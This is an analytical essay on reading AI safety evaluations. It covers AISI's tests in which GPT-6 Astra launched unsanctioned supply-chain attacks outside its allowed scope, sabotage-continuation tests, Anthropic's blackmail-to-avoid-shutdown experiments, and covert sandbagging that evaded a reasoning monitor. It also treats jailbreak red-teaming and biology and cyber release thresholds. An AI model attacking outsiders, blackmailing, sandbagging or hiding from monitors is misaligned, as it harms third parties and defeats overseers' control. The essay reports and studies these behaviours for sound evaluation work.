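AISI then built a safer version of the same situation, in which it could run many more trials. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) used a more realistic version of the simulated hacking challenges reported in Astra's system card, where someone seems to have left the internet on by accident. Claude Opus 5 usually simulated the network, the websites and the people, so Astra could not reach any real system.

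The team had a model write 100 scenarios, with guidance on what kinds of situation were likely to produce the behavior, and ran each scenario five times. Most runs began with a *compaction message*, a summary of an agent's work that lets it continue after it runs out of room for the full record. One message describes more than 19 hours of failed attempts. This let the testers start at the point where an agent has tried everything obvious, without running the agent for 19 hours first.

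Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outside open-source project in AISI's tests. A pre-release version of Astra tried in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. GPT-5.5 never did, but AISI tested it on fewer scenarios.

The 29.2% isn't a ceiling even for these scenarios. Runs often ended with the agent stuck at an earlier step, such as creating a false identity, and Souly and colleagues say longer runs might have produced higher rates.

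The measured rate isn't an estimate of the rate in use either, because AISI designed the scenarios to bring out the behavior and turned off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block it. The rate also depends heavily on details of the set-up. The instructions already listed the networks that the agent was allowed to attack, and the internet wasn't among them. Adding one sentence, "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", cut the number of attacks from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49 on a set of ten scenarios. In an earlier and less realistic round of tests, which OpenAI published with Astra's release, the rate was 12%.

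### Why the comparison can still hold

Suppose one real session in a million resembles AISI's simulations, and the models behave there as they did in the test. Astra would attack in 0.29 sessions per million and Sol in 0.06. If such sessions are ten times as common, both rates are ten times as high. Astra's rate is 4.6 times Sol's in either case, because the unknown share of such sessions multiplies both rates and cancels. A tester can therefore learn which model is worse in this situation, and by roughly how much, without knowing how often the situation arises.

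The scenarios have to be fair to both models. AISI picked out ten of the 100 because Astra misbehaved in them most often in early tests, so a comparison on those ten alone would have been biased against Astra. But those ten can't account for the gap between the models on the full set. If each model had 500 runs, and Astra had attacked in all 50 of its runs on the ten scenarios, it would still have attacked in 21% of its other 450 runs. Sol's rate on the other 450 could not have been above 7%.

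A harder problem is that an attack takes skill as well as willingness. If Sol were as willing as Astra but got stuck earlier, it would still score lower. That score would suggest that Sol would do less damage, but not that it is better aligned.

Astra's suspicion that it was in a simulation may also explain part of the gap, though Souly and colleagues can't say how much. Astra raised this possibility more often than the older models did, and sometimes gave it as a reason for attacking.

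The transcripts make that explanation hard to rely on. Astra often described the same target as real at one point and simulated at another, and it sometimes attacked a target it had called probably real. It declared one file's fingerprint fake for having 63 characters instead of 64, when the fingerprint actually had 64. A model that attacks only what it believes to be fake is still dangerous if it makes mistakes like that.

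The gap might also narrow under supervision. On the ten scenarios where it had misbehaved most, Astra asked permission for a specific action in 82% of runs. An automated reply always told it to proceed using its best judgment, and it treated this as approval in 44% of runs. A person who answered "no" might have stopped many of Astra's attacks. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked, so that person would have had no request to refuse.

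Even a sound comparison covers only one situation, and the order of the two models is reversed in other tests. In the trap that OpenAI set on its hardest hacking problems, Sol attacked the forbidden system in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did. OpenAI repeatedly revised another test to bring out bad behavior. In that test, agents doing a browsing task found a message board with instructions to act improperly, for example by disclosing private information. Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none.

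Let s be the share of real sessions that resemble AISI's simulations, and t the share that resemble OpenAI's trap. Across both situations, Astra's attack rate is 0.292s, and Sol's is 0.063s + 0.554t. Astra is the riskier model only if s is more than about 2.4 times t. Nobody has measured either share, so the tests can't show which model is worse overall. They do support the narrower claim that Astra is more likely than Sol to go after outsiders on the internet when stuck on a hacking challenge with classifiers off.

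That is still worth knowing. A developer can act on it by blocking internet access during such work, whatever the overall ranking.

### Starting sabotage and continuing it

A tester can learn more from a mild and a harsh version of the same test than from either alone. AISI published such a pair in April 2026, in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*. The study followed the case study by Souly and colleagues, in which four models working as simulated research assistants committed no sabotage.

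In the mild version, the model has opportunities to sabotage safety research, but nothing in its instructions suggests it, and no model started to. In the harsh version, the model takes over a task in which earlier steps have already begun to undermine the research, and some models continued the sabotage.

These results are compatible because they measure different parts of the same risk. The chance of sustained sabotage in a session is b × c, where b is the chance that sabotage starts and c is the chance that the model then continues it. The harsh version sets b to 1 and measures c, while the mild version puts an upper bound on b. In a hypothetical example, 300 mild runs without sabotage would give a 95% upper bound of 1% on b. If the model continued the sabotage in 10% of harsh runs, sustained sabotage would occur in at most about 0.1% of sessions.

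This calculation could be too optimistic for two reasons. First, a model that starts sabotage itself is probably more likely to continue than one placed partway through sabotage it didn't start, so the harsh version may understate c for the sessions that matter most. Second, something other than the model might start the sabotage, such as a malicious user or another agent. In AISI's July incident, agents picked up accounts and materials that earlier agents had left for them. Where many agents pass work to one another, b could be much higher than a test of a single agent suggests.

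The compaction messages in the Astra simulations similarly put the model in a situation it would seldom reach by itself, so the 29.2% is closer to c than to b × c. A forecast would also need the chance that an agent in real use ends up in such a situation, which depends on how often people give agents nearly impossible tasks and leave them running overnight.

A result from a harsh test in one kind of work may not apply to another, either. According to OpenAI's system card, AISI also gave Astra the mild sabotage test and found no sabotage.

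### Breaking into a hardened network

The same four readings apply when a model "fails" a capability test by completing the dangerous task. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a cyber range that simulates a fictional research company's network, and expected it to withstand every model released in 2026. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it had no planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, broke in on every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in.

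Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, if its true success rate were below 78%, the chance of 12 successes in a row would be less than 5%. So 78% is a 95% lower bound on the model's success rate on this network, under these conditions.

It is much less clear what this implies for a real company, because the test was harsher than reality in some respects and milder in others:

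| Made the break-in easier | Made the break-in harder |
|---|---|
| AISI had disabled the models' safeguards | No human steered the model |
| Nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms | AISI could have used better software around the model |
| AISI had turned off some of Windows's built-in protections | AISI could have set larger budgets |
| A router mistake let the models reach inner systems directly | The network had none of the old systems that clutter most real ones |

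The test was easier than attacking a real company in some ways and harder in others, so the result is neither a ceiling nor a floor on the models' success rate against real companies. Their success also doesn't show that they could have broken into the outer machines, because the router mistake meant they didn't have to.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the network's design, interpreted the result similarly. Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh, the centre's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned against taking it as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization or evade a capable security team. He still urged organizations to reassess their risks. That seems right, since most of the precautions are sensible anyway and a company doesn't need an exact probability to justify them.

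The comparison between models is the most reliable part of the result, because all three faced the same network. A typical successful run cost $429 and took 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra. With GPT-6.2 Astra it cost $168, about 60% less, and took 15.4 hours. An attacker who can't afford to try many networks at $429 a run might be able to at $168.

### The dispute over contrived scenarios

Most tests of bad behavior use invented situations, and researchers disagree about how much can be learned from them. The best-known example is a set of experiments on "agentic misalignment" that Anthropic published in 2025. Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers control of email at fictional companies. In one scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. Anthropic acknowledged that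 it had deliberately left the models few other options, and said it knew of no such behavior in real use.

Summerfield and colleagues, including AISI researchers, criticized this kind of work later that year in *Lessons from a Chimp*. They compared it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. In their view, the ape researchers had been too quick to see human traits in the animals, relied too much on striking anecdotes, and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing. They saw the same faults in research on AI "scheming" and asked for proper control conditions and more careful language.

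Both sides can agree that the model wrote the blackmail email but disagree about what that shows is possible. A critic can say that the experimenters wrote a story with an obvious next scene and the model supplied it. If so, the test shows that models continue stories, but it provides little evidence about whether a model has aims it would pursue by blackmail.

Defenders of these tests have two good answers. First, a model that sends a blackmail email has still done so even if it acted because the story seemed to call for it, and a real inbox might one day contain a similar story. Second, situations that look contrived arise when people use a product often enough. If one session in 10 million resembles the scenario, a service with a billion sessions a year will have about 100 such sessions annually.

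Anthropic's data also give some evidence that the model wasn't only playing along. Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was in a test. This isn't conclusive, because something other than the model's stated belief may have caused the difference.

AISI's July incident has strengthened the defenders' case. An agent tried to deceive real people even though nobody had written a story about deception. AISI says goal-directed deception of this kind had been largely theoretical until recently. But a critic can point out that the agent was in a hacking exercise, that some prompts were faulty, and that AISI doesn't know whether the agent understood that the people were real.

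The Astra simulations meet some of the critics' demands. Souly and colleagues compared prompts with and without the extra sentence about scope. They also checked whether anything in the prompts encouraged the attacks, and concluded that nothing did. They saw similar behavior in scenarios without compaction messages, though they had selected those scenarios for misbehavior by Sol. Removing artificial features one at a time and seeing how much of the behavior remains is a better way to answer the charge of contrivance than arguing about whether a scenario is realistic. When AISI removed the ambiguity about scope, 8% of runs still ended in an attack.

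Copying real incidents makes scenarios more believable but limits the failures they can reveal. AISI built these simulations around a failure that had already happened. It says that spotting kinds of failure that no earlier model has shown is still an urgent and unsolved problem.

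## How developers turn ceilings into release decisions

To decide whether to release a model, someone has to compare its test result with a tolerance. The European food rules give tolerances in milligrams per kilogram, but AI developers mostly describe theirs in words. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, a model is High in biology, one level below Critical, if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI accepts the risk of releasing a model below High without special safeguards, so the High threshold serves as the tolerance for such a release.

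A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The simplest kind for an AI model is an *inability argument*, an argument that the model can't cause the harm even if somebody tries to make it do so. It doesn't depend on who has the model or whether its safeguards work, but it needs a ceiling on the model's capabilities that is below the threshold.

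### The inability argument for gpt-oss

OpenAI needed an inability argument for gpt-oss because anyone who downloaded the weights could train away the refusals. Put in steps, the argument is:

1. OpenAI's retrained version is at least as dangerous as any version an attacker will make.
2. The retrained version is no more capable than o3.
3. o3 is below High.
4. So gpt-oss is below High, whoever retrains it.

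The first step relies on Wallace and colleagues' imitation of a skilled, well-funded attacker who could also collect dangerous training data. They note that a novice probably couldn't have assembled some of their biology data, so their result should overstate what a novice would achieve.

The second step is roughly true in biology. Of OpenAI's tests, the retrained model beat o3 on only one, by one point. On four more tests run by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, the two models did about equally well on average. OpenAI used a helpful-only version of o3, so refusals didn't lower o3's score.

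In cybersecurity, the team trained gpt-oss on 264 competition hacking puzzles and tested it on held-out professional-level puzzles. It still scored below o3. No model, including o3, completed any of five cyber ranges without hints. The training barely raised the score on professional puzzles, partly because gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The retrained model also left its web browser unused 74% of the time. The team tried training on worked examples and several ways of picking the best of many attempts, but none added more than four percentage points.

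An attacker can also keep trying. Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to the scores and estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. They think a well-funded attacker could make that many attempts when searching open-source code for flaws in a private laboratory, where failures go unnoticed. Hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably set off alarms, so the same score implies a much tighter limit on attacks there.

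### How much room the comparison leaves

Wallace and colleagues admit that they may have underestimated what gpt-oss can do. Their training data was small and patchy, with many cryptography puzzles but no examples of flaws newly discovered in real software. Their tools were simple, and other researchers have gotten better results with software that divides the work among several copies of a model.

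OpenAI had also removed or thinned out some biology material before training gpt-oss, and an attacker could put it back. The evidence suggests this wouldn't help much. The retrained gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained on roughly twice as much of the biology data. That is reassuring about attackers, but it also means that thinning out the data removed little of the capability.

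An undershoot matters more when a model scores close to the threshold. Suppose that High begins at 60 points on some test, o3 scores 55 and the retrained gpt-oss scores 52. If better methods would add seven points, gpt-oss would still be below High, but nine points would put it over. Scoring below o3 shows that gpt-oss is at least as far below the threshold as o3, so the argument is strongest where o3 was far below it. OpenAI judged that o3 was well below High in cybersecurity. The margin may have been much smaller in biology, because OpenAI was already treating another of its products, ChatGPT Agent, as High.

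Most of the failures that held gpt-oss back in cybersecurity had little to do with hacking, according to Wallace and colleagues. The model managed its time badly, misread the output of its tools and gave up too soon on promising ideas. This is also a concern, because better software around a model can often correct such faults, and people can write that software without knowing anything about hacking. So although the gap was larger in cybersecurity, ordinary progress may close it faster.

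OpenAI may still have been right to publish gpt-oss. The team had better methods than nearly any attacker at the time, and most differences in the set-up favored gpt-oss over the models it was compared with. But the result better supports the claim that gpt-oss was "probably below High in 2025, with a margin of unknown size" than the claim that it is "below High", and as methods improve, OpenAI can't withdraw copies that fail a retest.

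### Absolute and marginal tolerances

OpenAI's second argument for the release was that people could already download models nearly as good. An *absolute tolerance* limits the total risk once the model is out, while a *marginal tolerance* limits only the risk the release adds to that from existing models.

Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. On most biology tests, at least one of the three scored at or near the level gpt-oss reached before malicious fine-tuning. After that fine-tuning, gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the four, though often by a small margin. On SecureBio's tests, it averaged three to five points more than the DeepSeek model with a browser. The team concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability without advancing the frontier much.

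A marginal claim, about what a release adds to existing models, needs different evidence from an absolute claim about the new model alone. The most a release can add is the ceiling on the new model minus the floor on the best existing one. The team hadn't retrained the other three models, so their scores were floors, and the true difference was probably smaller than the measured one. This error is safe because it overstates what gpt-oss adds, but underestimating gpt-oss itself is still dangerous.

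Developers may judge a release by the marginal risk it adds, because withholding a model protects almost nobody if anyone can already download an equally dangerous one. But small increases can add up over repeated releases. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 40 on a test where 60 would be dangerous, and developers accept any release that raises the best score by no more than three points. Seven releases can raise it to 61, even though each one passed. Wallace and colleagues warn about this accumulation and say that developers should also consider absolute risk.

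The two tolerances are best used together, with the marginal limit applied in addition to the limit on total risk. A release that adds little to a low risk is fine. If the existing risk is already too high, adding only a little doesn't make the total acceptable, and the existing models are also a reason to worry.

### "Cannot rule out" and the burden of proof

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity under its framework. OpenAI therefore couldn't rely on an inability argument for Astra. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general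 goal.

Although OpenAI had not shown that Astra was Critical, it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and monitored every use of it as an agent, including in training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place.

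The phrase matters because it decides who has to prove what. Suppose a score of 30% on a hacking test would be dangerous. A developer can presume that a model is safe until tests show otherwise, or presume that it is dangerous until tests show otherwise:

| What the tests establish | If the developer presumes safety | If the developer presumes danger |
|---|---|---|
| The model has reached 35% | Add safeguards | Add safeguards |
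| The model has reached 22% and might reach 40% | Carry on | Add safeguards |
| The model can't exceed 25% | Carry on | Carry on |

The presumptions differ only in the middle row, but many real results belong there because testers can usually establish a floor but often not a useful ceiling.

The presumption also affects a developer's incentive to test well. A developer that presumes safety can go ahead with a release after a low-effort test finds nothing. Under a presumption of danger, the same test leaves a wide gap between floor and ceiling, and the developer has to add safeguards that a better test might have shown to be unnecessary.

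According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, the company released the model with its ASL-3 safeguards, a stricter set of protections, because it couldn't rule out that the model would give the kind of help with weapons that calls for them.

The weak point is that the developer decides what counts as ruling something out. Taken literally, "cannot rule out" would apply to nearly every capable model, since nobody can exclude every undiscovered method of using one. In practice it has to mean that the result would cross the threshold after a reasonable allowance for error. In its announcement, OpenAI describes Astra's preliminary results as strong but doesn't say how large an allowance it made, so an outsider couldn't have predicted whether the company would say "cannot rule out" or "below".

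### Why a floor was enough to call Astra Critical

On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold. OpenAI didn't need a ceiling to conclude this, because observing a model do something is enough to show that it can.

The first piece of evidence was Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, which asks models to turn known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser, into working attacks. The score overstates Astra's ability because, OpenAI reports, in one task Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and used a different published one from memory. OpenAI therefore built a new test set from 20 more recently published flaws. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also discovered and used two previously unreported flaws.

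OpenAI's experts then had Astra attack a well-protected browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised it for safety but couldn't give it ideas. Astra broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours, but they later found that this copy lacked some of the defenses in the public version. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to that version. On the operating system, it found a flaw and used it to take control within 12 hours.

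An outside company, Irregular, got more mixed results. According to OpenAI, Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in attacking real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

One browser and one operating system are weak evidence for a claim about "many" hardened systems, and Irregular's result seems to count against that claim, although the two companies may have meant different things by "hardened". I still wouldn't expect a stricter reading to change the decision much, because one of the two possible mistakes is so much worse than the other.

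Wrongly calling Astra Critical makes it somewhat less convenient for users, but wrongly calling it safe could leave attackers with a tool that the safeguards weren't built to contain.

### Negative findings that rest on lower bounds

For the same model, OpenAI had to decide about biology, and here it needed ceilings. Astra refuses many biology questions, which lowers its scores. OpenAI therefore counted every refusal as a correct answer, much as a food laboratory may assume that all of an additive ends up in the food:

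| Test for the High level | Danger line | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting with images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

With the adjustment, Astra crossed the threshold on a third test. OpenAI treated the model as High as a precaution and said that later laboratory studies might change that classification.

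Critical in biology means that a model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole engineering process without human help. Astra stayed on the safe side of the line on all four of OpenAI's tests for this level:

| Test for the Critical level | Danger line | Astra's best reported score |
|---|---|---|
| Which variants of a virus shell will assemble | 0.600 | 0.528 |
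| How small changes affect a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Which animals' cells bat coronaviruses can enter | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| How bacterial viruses will evolve (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

OpenAI concluded that Astra didn't need to be treated as Critical. But the same document describes its evaluations as "a lower bound on potential capabilities", which further prompting or training could raise, so results below the Critical threshold don't show that the model itself is below it. The conclusion therefore depends on how far below the threshold the results fall. The margins look comfortable on the second and third tests and narrow on the first.

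The thresholds are also uncertain. OpenAI set the ones for the three new tests after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It says they are difficult to set and expects to change them.

A model could also hide that it has crossed a threshold by deliberately underperforming, or sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had sandbagged. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model trying to sandbag covertly. If Astra had held back by the same proportion on the virus-shell test, its real score would be about 0.65, which is above the threshold. Its scores on the protein and coronavirus tests would still be below the threshold. This is only a rough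 illustration, since the tests use different scales and OpenAI had instructed the model to sandbag.

### Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic's counterpart to OpenAI's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known weapons that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon.

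In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which is the same underlying model with safeguards for general use, Anthropic treats the first threshold, CB-1, as reached and the second as not reached. It says it would put the model in the CB-1 class unless it had compelling evidence to the contrary. It also says it may analyze a threshold in less detail once the matching safeguards are in place, because less then depends on the answer. That is a sensible use of effort, but it means readers can infer little about how dangerous the model is from its being treated as CB-1.

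Anthropic called the judgment on CB-2 "much less clear and obvious" than for earlier models. The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold came from a planning exercise about protecting crops from an engineered fungus. Three plant disease specialists and three general microbiologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defense. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams. Expert graders thought the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

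Anthropic reads this as a sign that the model had canceled out the specialists' advantage, but six teams are too few to establish that. If the kind of biologist made no difference, generalist teams would take the top two places 20% of the time by chance. Every team also had the model, so the exercise doesn't show how far ahead the specialists would have been without it.

Anthropic gives two main reasons for its negative finding:

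- The model was weak at open-ended invention. It recombined published ideas well but rarely produced anything that reviewers considered new, and its designs were often too complicated.
- Its strategic judgment was poor. It carried out plans containing flaws that it had noticed itself, and it underestimated how errors add up over a long project.

In a separate trial, five teams of three people used the model to plan a catastrophic biological attack, and every plan turned out to have critical gaps. This is useful evidence, but five teams is a very small sample. If the teams were independent, the 95% upper bound on the rate of plans without critical gaps would be 45%.

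Anthropic adds that models usually do worse in real work than in tests, and that getting the best scientific work out of them takes a lot of expertise. The need for expertise is a good reason to expect little harm from ordinary users, but it is much less relevant to CB-2, which concerns well-funded teams that can hire experts. Anthropic also couldn't test whether the model's designs would work, and this missing evidence doesn't favor either answer.

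A tolerance constrains release decisions only if the developer sets it before seeing how capable the next model is, so changes to a threshold's wording matter too. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record of changes in companies' documents, describes an earlier version of CB-2 that covered assisting moderately resourced teams with expert support. The newer version requires that the model be able to replace world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls the change a clarification. But its card says that Mythos 5 can probably speed up expert teams working on new biological weapons and materially increase their chances of success. That sounds closer to the old threshold than to the new one, so whether the model meets CB-2 may depend partly on the rewording.

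Despite the "below CB-2" result, Anthropic added classifiers that block advanced biology research in Fable 5 and began a program to give vetted researchers access to the full capability. It rated the catastrophic risk from new weapons as low but higher than for any previous model.

### An outside check on the finding

In September, Anthropic reached the same two conclusions about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty about CB-2. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment posted on the forum LessWrong, agrees that the model is probably below CB-2 but criticizes the evidence as thin. The finding relies heavily on the opinions of experts, possibly fewer than ten, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

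The reviewers also suspect under-elicitation. In an RNA sequence design test, the model had a budget of one million tokens, worth about $50, while human participants had two to three hours of skilled time. The reviewers estimate that the humans had two to ten times the resources. They ask Anthropic to raise the budget or show how the score changes with it. McFadyen and colleagues used that check to see whether a score had stopped rising.

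The reviewers are most concerned that Anthropic reported no independent assessment of this risk, although it had given outsiders a near-final model to examine for other risks. Anthropic may have good reasons for keeping the details of weapons tests private, but it could still let a qualified outsider see them and publish a conclusion.

### Ceilings borrowed from stronger models

Developers sometimes rely on a stronger model's results instead of repeating this testing for a new model. Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 was below its threshold for automating AI research because it scored lower than Mythos 5 on every automated test. OpenAI didn't run its Critical biology tests on GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all the tests for the High level. The comparison of gpt-oss with o3 relied on the same reasoning.

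Clearing a model by comparison with a more capable one saves effort and is often reasonable, but it makes many decisions depend on one assessment. If Anthropic misjudged Mythos 5, it probably also misjudged the models it cleared by comparison. A developer's strongest model yet, for which a ceiling matters most, can't be cleared this way because there is no stronger model to compare it with. Anthropic says it had to assess Mythos 5 directly on automated research for this reason, whereas its two preceding models had inherited a bound from a more capable one.

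### When the ceiling is above the tolerance

Once a developer can no longer say that a model is unable to cause a harm, it has to argue that safeguards will prevent that harm. For Astra, OpenAI had to cover both people misusing the model and the model taking unauthorized actions itself, as it did in AISI's simulated supply-chain attacks.

The case for release now depends almost entirely on the safeguards. OpenAI measured how often Astra would write a demonstration attack for a known type of security task. It reports that Astra completed 2.4% of these requests with the standard safeguards and 92% with the looser settings that vetted defenders receive. Both figures come from the same model, so the 2.4% rate is not evidence that Astra is unable to write such attacks.

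Safeguards also need harsh tests, and these too depend on dominance. OpenAI let the attackers in its tests read Astra's reasoning and the internal safety rules, which real attackers can't see. One part of this work used computing equal to about 200,000 hours on an A100, a powerful AI chip. The automated attackers found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help write attacks, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four outside companies, which could see when each layer of safeguards had blocked them, found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity.

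These results don't show that the safeguards are unbreakable. OpenAI expects any model of this type to have some universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests. It aims to make them slow and difficult to find, and to react quickly when somebody finds one.

In biology, OpenAI worries less about a single missed refusal because it thinks an attacker would need repeated, tailored help. SecureBio found that Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, so about 17% got through. Suppose an attacker needs ten answers, and each request has a 17% chance of getting through. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of getting all ten without retrying is about one in 50 million. But if one trick works on every request, that chance could be as high as 17%. Retries also help the attacker, which is why OpenAI also monitors accounts and bans some.

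The second route is harder to close. OpenAI monitors Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a task automatically. But it warns that the monitor may miss misbehavior or act too late. When OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a planted target and merely mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning, that monitor caught far fewer attacks. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught all of them. This result favors monitoring a model's actions over relying on its written reasoning, at least when the actions are as blatant as these.

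All of these protections depend on the developer keeping control of the weights. Anthropic says that a sophisticated state that made a determined effort could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological capabilities without the safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. It doesn't believe that states are making this a priority, or that the danger is greater than for other models on the market. The second reason only compares Mythos 5's risk with that of other models, so several companies with equally stealable models could all give it.

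If an open-weight model's ceiling is too high, its developer can't rely on any of these protections. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open-weight models might eventually reach High. They suggest research on models that resist harmful retraining, and investment in society's ability to withstand biological and computer attacks.
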